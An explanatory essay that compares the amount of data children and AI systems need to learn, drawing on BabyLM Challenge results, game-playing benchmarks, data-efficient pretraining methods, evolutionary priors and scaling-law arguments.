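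Few companies publish how much text their newest models train on, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen 3 models. The ratio is

36 trillion tokens ÷ 100 million words = 360,000 tokens per word

A word averages about 1.3 to 2 tokens, so Qwen 3 trains on roughly 180,000 to 280,000 times as many words as the child hears, a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* puts the usual gap at three or four orders of magnitude, but the first challenge took place in 2023 and training sets have grown since.

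Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar estimate for adults in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. By his figures, a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour reaches some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The newest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is from 50,000 to more than a million times as many.

### What a word count leaves out

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had already sent the brain 57 times as much data as a large language model's training text contained. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits, an eighth as much. With a million fibres per eye, 20 per cent extra for the second eye (which sees mostly the same scene) and 200 million waking seconds,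 a 12-year-old has received

10 × 1 million × 1.2 × 200 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token, so the child receives 15 times as many bits.

Patel counts the same experience differently and puts a person's total, across all the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far fewer than the model's. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of it is new.

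Blind and deaf people provide better evidence than either calculation. Vision supplies most of the brain's sensory data, yet people who are born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern accepts that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but notes that their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. So the amount of sensory data can't explain the gap. A child's having some direct contact with the world, through whichever senses work, could still matter.

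Children can also choose what to explore and ask questions, which could in theory greatly reduce how much data they need. Gwern doubts in his essay that this explains much, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

The comparison is also unfair to the models because they learn more than a child does. From 100 million words, a child becomes fluent in one or two languages and gains a child's knowledge of the world, while a large model trained on trillions of tokens learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a working knowledge of law and chemistry. A fair comparison requires training a network on as many words as a child gets and testing it on what children learn.

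### Language models on a child's budget

Each year, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The standard collection for the Strict track includes 29 million words of speech to children, along with children's books, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, the rules have also limited the total number of words a model may see, counting repeats, to ten times its track's word limit.

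*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On a set of language understanding tasks, all the entries scored below both the Llama model and people. In the Strict track, the best new entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the previous year's winner at 63.0.

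The 2026 results show a similar pattern. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) presents SubSegDeBERTa, a model that learns how to split words into pieces as it trains. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of a standard GPT-2 design. Both models were trained on 100 million words.

| Test | Random choice | GPT-2 design | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
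| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Passing on properties to new concepts | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Keeping track of objects in boxes | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar but did little better than chance on everything else. Models trained on a tenth of the text did similarly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading Strict-Small entries as of 8 September 2026, two of them from the team that wrote the paper. Grammar scores ranged from 67 to 73 per cent and object-tracking scores from 17 to 29 per cent. The team's best entry led the public ranking with an overall score of 42.25, but the best entry from outside the team scored 41.80, so no method was far ahead.

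Wilcox (2025) fairly concludes from the first challenge that networks can learn robust facts about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way people do. Their most important weakness for this comparison may be in learning itself. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the models with prompts alone, instead of training them further for each task, but concluded that in-context learning, which lets large models pick things up quickly, doesn't develop reliably from so little text. Earlier work had found that the internal mechanism it requires appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more language than a child encounters.

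The challenge has also tested whether correction and pictures help. In one design, the model continued a passage, a larger model corrected the result, and the first model trained on the corrected version. The best entry that learned from a teacher scored 54.4 on language tasks, well below the 63.0 that the earlier winner reached from plain text. Baseline models trained on text and captioned pictures scored at most 55.8. Corrections from a larger model and captioned pictures are weak substitutes for a parent's corrections and what a child sees, so these scores don't show that correction and sight are useless to a child.

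In 2024, researchers at New York University published an experiment using 61 hours of video and sound from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match what the child saw with the words spoken at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that ordinary gradient descent can link words to objects using only a small part of one child's experience. The experiment tested a few dozen common nouns at most, and the network did not learn to talk.

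### Learning a game in two hours

Games allow a stricter comparison because people and programs can play for the same length of time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II after the equivalent of about 13,300 years of play against itself, while people get good at the game in less than a year.

Later systems need far less. In a test called Atari 100k, a program gets 100,000 moves, or about two hours, to learn each of 26 old video games. Researchers usually rescale the results as

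(program's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)

so that 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as the human player. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, had a median of 1.29 and an average of 2.43.

It achieves this by learning a model of the game, which it uses before each move to predict the likely results of different actions. It also re-evaluates earlier play as its estimates improve, and learns from it again. Together, these methods give it much more training than two hours of play would otherwise provide.

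The average covers large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Demon Attack, a fast shooting game, it scored about 23,000 to the human's 2,000. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning much, it scored 100 and the human scored about 70,000.

People's advantage in games like these comes largely from what they already know. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 by changing the graphics of a simple platform game. Players normally finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Such changes mostly didn't affect a reinforcement learning program, because it had never relied on prior knowledge of those objects.

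Learned models also help in more complicated games. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised entirely inside its own simulation of the game and did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. People still learn the game in far less than 2,500 hours, though they already know what trees, tools and caves are.

### Spending computation instead of data

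Language models may need so much text partly because developers have had no reason to use less. New text has been plentiful and computation expensive, so developers usually train a model on each passage about once. If gradient descent itself caused the gap between models and brains, changing this practice would do little to close it.

The obvious change is to repeat the data. Earlier work found that up to four passes over a text are almost as useful as four times as much new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that with many more passes, or much larger models, the network eventually overfits and gets worse on new text. Stronger weight decay prevents this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

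w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to memorise details of single passages. The best λ was 30 times the usual value. With that setting, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting.

Ensembles further reduce the amount of data needed. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, and the benefit is largest when the models make different mistakes.

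In a later version of the work, *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that these methods together need 5.17 times less data than their baseline. They extrapolated this factor from smaller models and ensembles to the limit that ever larger ones would approach. They worked with 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person's language by adulthood. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but they trained a single model, an eighth of the size, to imitate it and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit.

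Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a larger saving in data. Its ensemble of models, with 1.8 billion weights each and 18 billion in total, trained on 100 million tokens. By Q Labs' account, it matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Later work under the same rules reported a saving of about 12.9 times.

A network can also learn more from the same text if the text is rewritten. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, finds pairs of related documents in the training set and trains a model to produce one from the other. The model then writes new documents, which are added to the training data. In the best case, this gave about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

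All these methods use gradient descent, so a factor of roughly 5 to 13 in the data needed evidently comes from how developers usually apply it. That is a large reduction for a few months of work, and nobody knows how much further it can go, but it is small next to a 200,000-fold gap. The BabyLM rules allow only ten passes over the data, which excludes some of the heaviest repetition, so networks may be able to learn more from a child's amount of data than the challenge has shown. Kim and colleagues predict that the reduction will persist with more data, but the experiments so far used very small training sets by the standards of commercial models.

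### Whether evolution supplied the missing experience

The most popular explanation for the rest of the gap is that people don't start from nothing. The columnist at The Transmitter says animals need little data because evolution found solutions and passed them on through the genome. On this view, a toddler can recognise dogs after seeing two of them partly because millions of ancestors had to tell one animal from another.

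The genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, far too few to store anything like a pretrained model's weights. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, such as drives that make a child attend to faces or seek out new things.

The genome is too small to store extensive knowledge, but it could store habits of learning, which might take up little space. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model, before it saw any text, on patterns from grids of cells that change according to simple random rules. To predict the next state, the model had to infer the rule from earlier states. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from random weights. Starting with the patterns helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. A short program can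 generate all the patterns, so a small amount of stored information can reduce the real data a learner needs. However, the saving was modest compared with the gap that the evolutionary explanation has to account for.

Children learn to read and do algebra from a tiny fraction of the examples that a network trained from scratch would need, even though natural selection had little chance to build circuits for either skill. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Algebra is younger still. Whatever evolution supplied must therefore be general enough to help with tasks that our ancestors never faced.

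Two things make this less puzzling. A child who starts to read already speaks the language and can see, so they only have to learn how marks correspond to sounds. People also designed scripts and number systems for others to learn, and any that didn't suit human vision and memory probably wouldn't have spread. Neither point explains how people invented these systems, or how mathematicians master ideas that nobody designed to be easy.

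Patel also objects on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if pretraining does for a model what evolution did for us, a pretrained model should learn new skills as quickly as a person. Instead, he says, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each professional skill, and a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would try it once or twice. Models need so many attempts partly because they learn so little from a single reward.

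But large models do learn some things quickly. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, or copy a new notation from a single example. This in-context learning doesn't change the weights. Models are slower to make a new skill permanent and reliable, which people manage with some practice and sleep. Prior knowledge therefore explains a good deal of the gap between people and models in first attempts, but much less of the gap in lasting skills.

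### A better learning method, or more practice in the head

Some researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that the brain has a much better learning algorithm, but no one has found such an algorithm. Feedback alignment and the other learning rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain don't beat backpropagation on large networks. These rules are designed for cells that can use only local signals, so there is no particular reason to expect them to do better on a computer.

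The brain could instead be better at using each experience. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus repeat the same sequence of activity while it rests. People rehearse conversations and imagine what might go wrong. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 do something similar, but standard language model training mostly doesn't. If replay and imagination count as practice, a person has much more experience than their waking hours suggest. People who think the gap largely disappears when examined closely rely heavily on this point.

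Counting replay doesn't remove the gap, though. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest inside its own model, it would have only 100 games of real experience but would still have worked through 40 million. To match that, a person who plays 10,000 games over 20 years would have to imagine about 4,000 more for each one, or about 5,500 a day. People also pay little attention to the world while playing a game in their head, so imagined practice partly replaces real experience.

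The defenders' best reply is that most of this simulation could be unconscious and much faster than real time. Nobody has shown that the brain simulates anything on that scale. Replay is still useful to an engineer with little data and plenty of computation, but it doesn't fully explain why people need so few examples, because they seem to need few imagined examples too.

### Whether more connections allow learning from less

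Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same loss. Patel says the largest models have around 5 trillion weights. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, 20 times as many, so its size could partly explain why it needs less data.

The best-known formula for this is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to a large number of training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

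L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the term for weights equals β/α times the term for data. Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large. The term for weights disappears, and the term for data can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old value. The amount of data can then shrink by a factor of

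(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and about 7 with a later correction of the fit. Patel rounds the figure to 10 and argues that humans must be on a different curve, since no number of extra weights could close a gap of a factor of thousands or more.

The calculation is right, but the formula describes networks trained in the standard way, with little repetition of the data and the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues changed both. The formula can't be used to predict how an enormous network would perform if trained with methods designed for scarce data, and the savings from such methods have already reached the same size as the supposed limit. Nobody knows, either, whether a synapse is equivalent to one weight or many.

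Network size may matter more in self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a human driver. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, or about one for every 3,000 synapses in the driver's brain. Companies that have to use small networks can only make up for the small size with more data.

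### Knowledge per connection

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation famous, has used the same difference in size to argue the opposite. In a 2023 interview with Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship, he said that the largest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. He concluded that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

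By Hinton's measure, networks store far more knowledge per connection than brains do. If a chatbot stored only as much knowledge as one person, it would still store 100 times as much per connection, and it plainly holds more facts than that. But the measure favours chatbots, because it counts the kind of knowledge that people write down. Many of a person's synapses are used for seeing, moving and keeping balance, none of which a chatbot can do.

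A more basic reply is that the two systems face opposite problems. A model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text has 15 tokens for every weight, so it has to store knowledge compactly. A person who takes in 200 million tokens of language has 500,000 synapses for every token, so the brain has plenty of connections but has to learn as much as possible from each sentence. Backpropagation may be better at storing knowledge compactly, and the brain's method may be better at learning from limited data.

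This reply is weaker if visual input is included. A 12-year-old's brain has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes, or 24 bits per synapse, while the model's text comes to about 60 bits per weight. Most of the visual signal is redundant, so the brain probably has far more capacity than it needs, but the contrast with the model is less extreme than when only language is counted.

Experiments with scarce data have begun to bring networks closer to the brain's ratio of connections to experience. The Q Labs ensemble had 180 weights for every token of training text, whereas the Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens for every weight. The ensemble learned more from its text than a standard model does, but its ratio was still far below the brain's 500,000 connections per word. Nobody has trained a network with as many weights as the brain has connections (100 trillion) on as few words as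 a child hears (a few hundred million tokens), so we don't know how well gradient descent would do under those conditions.
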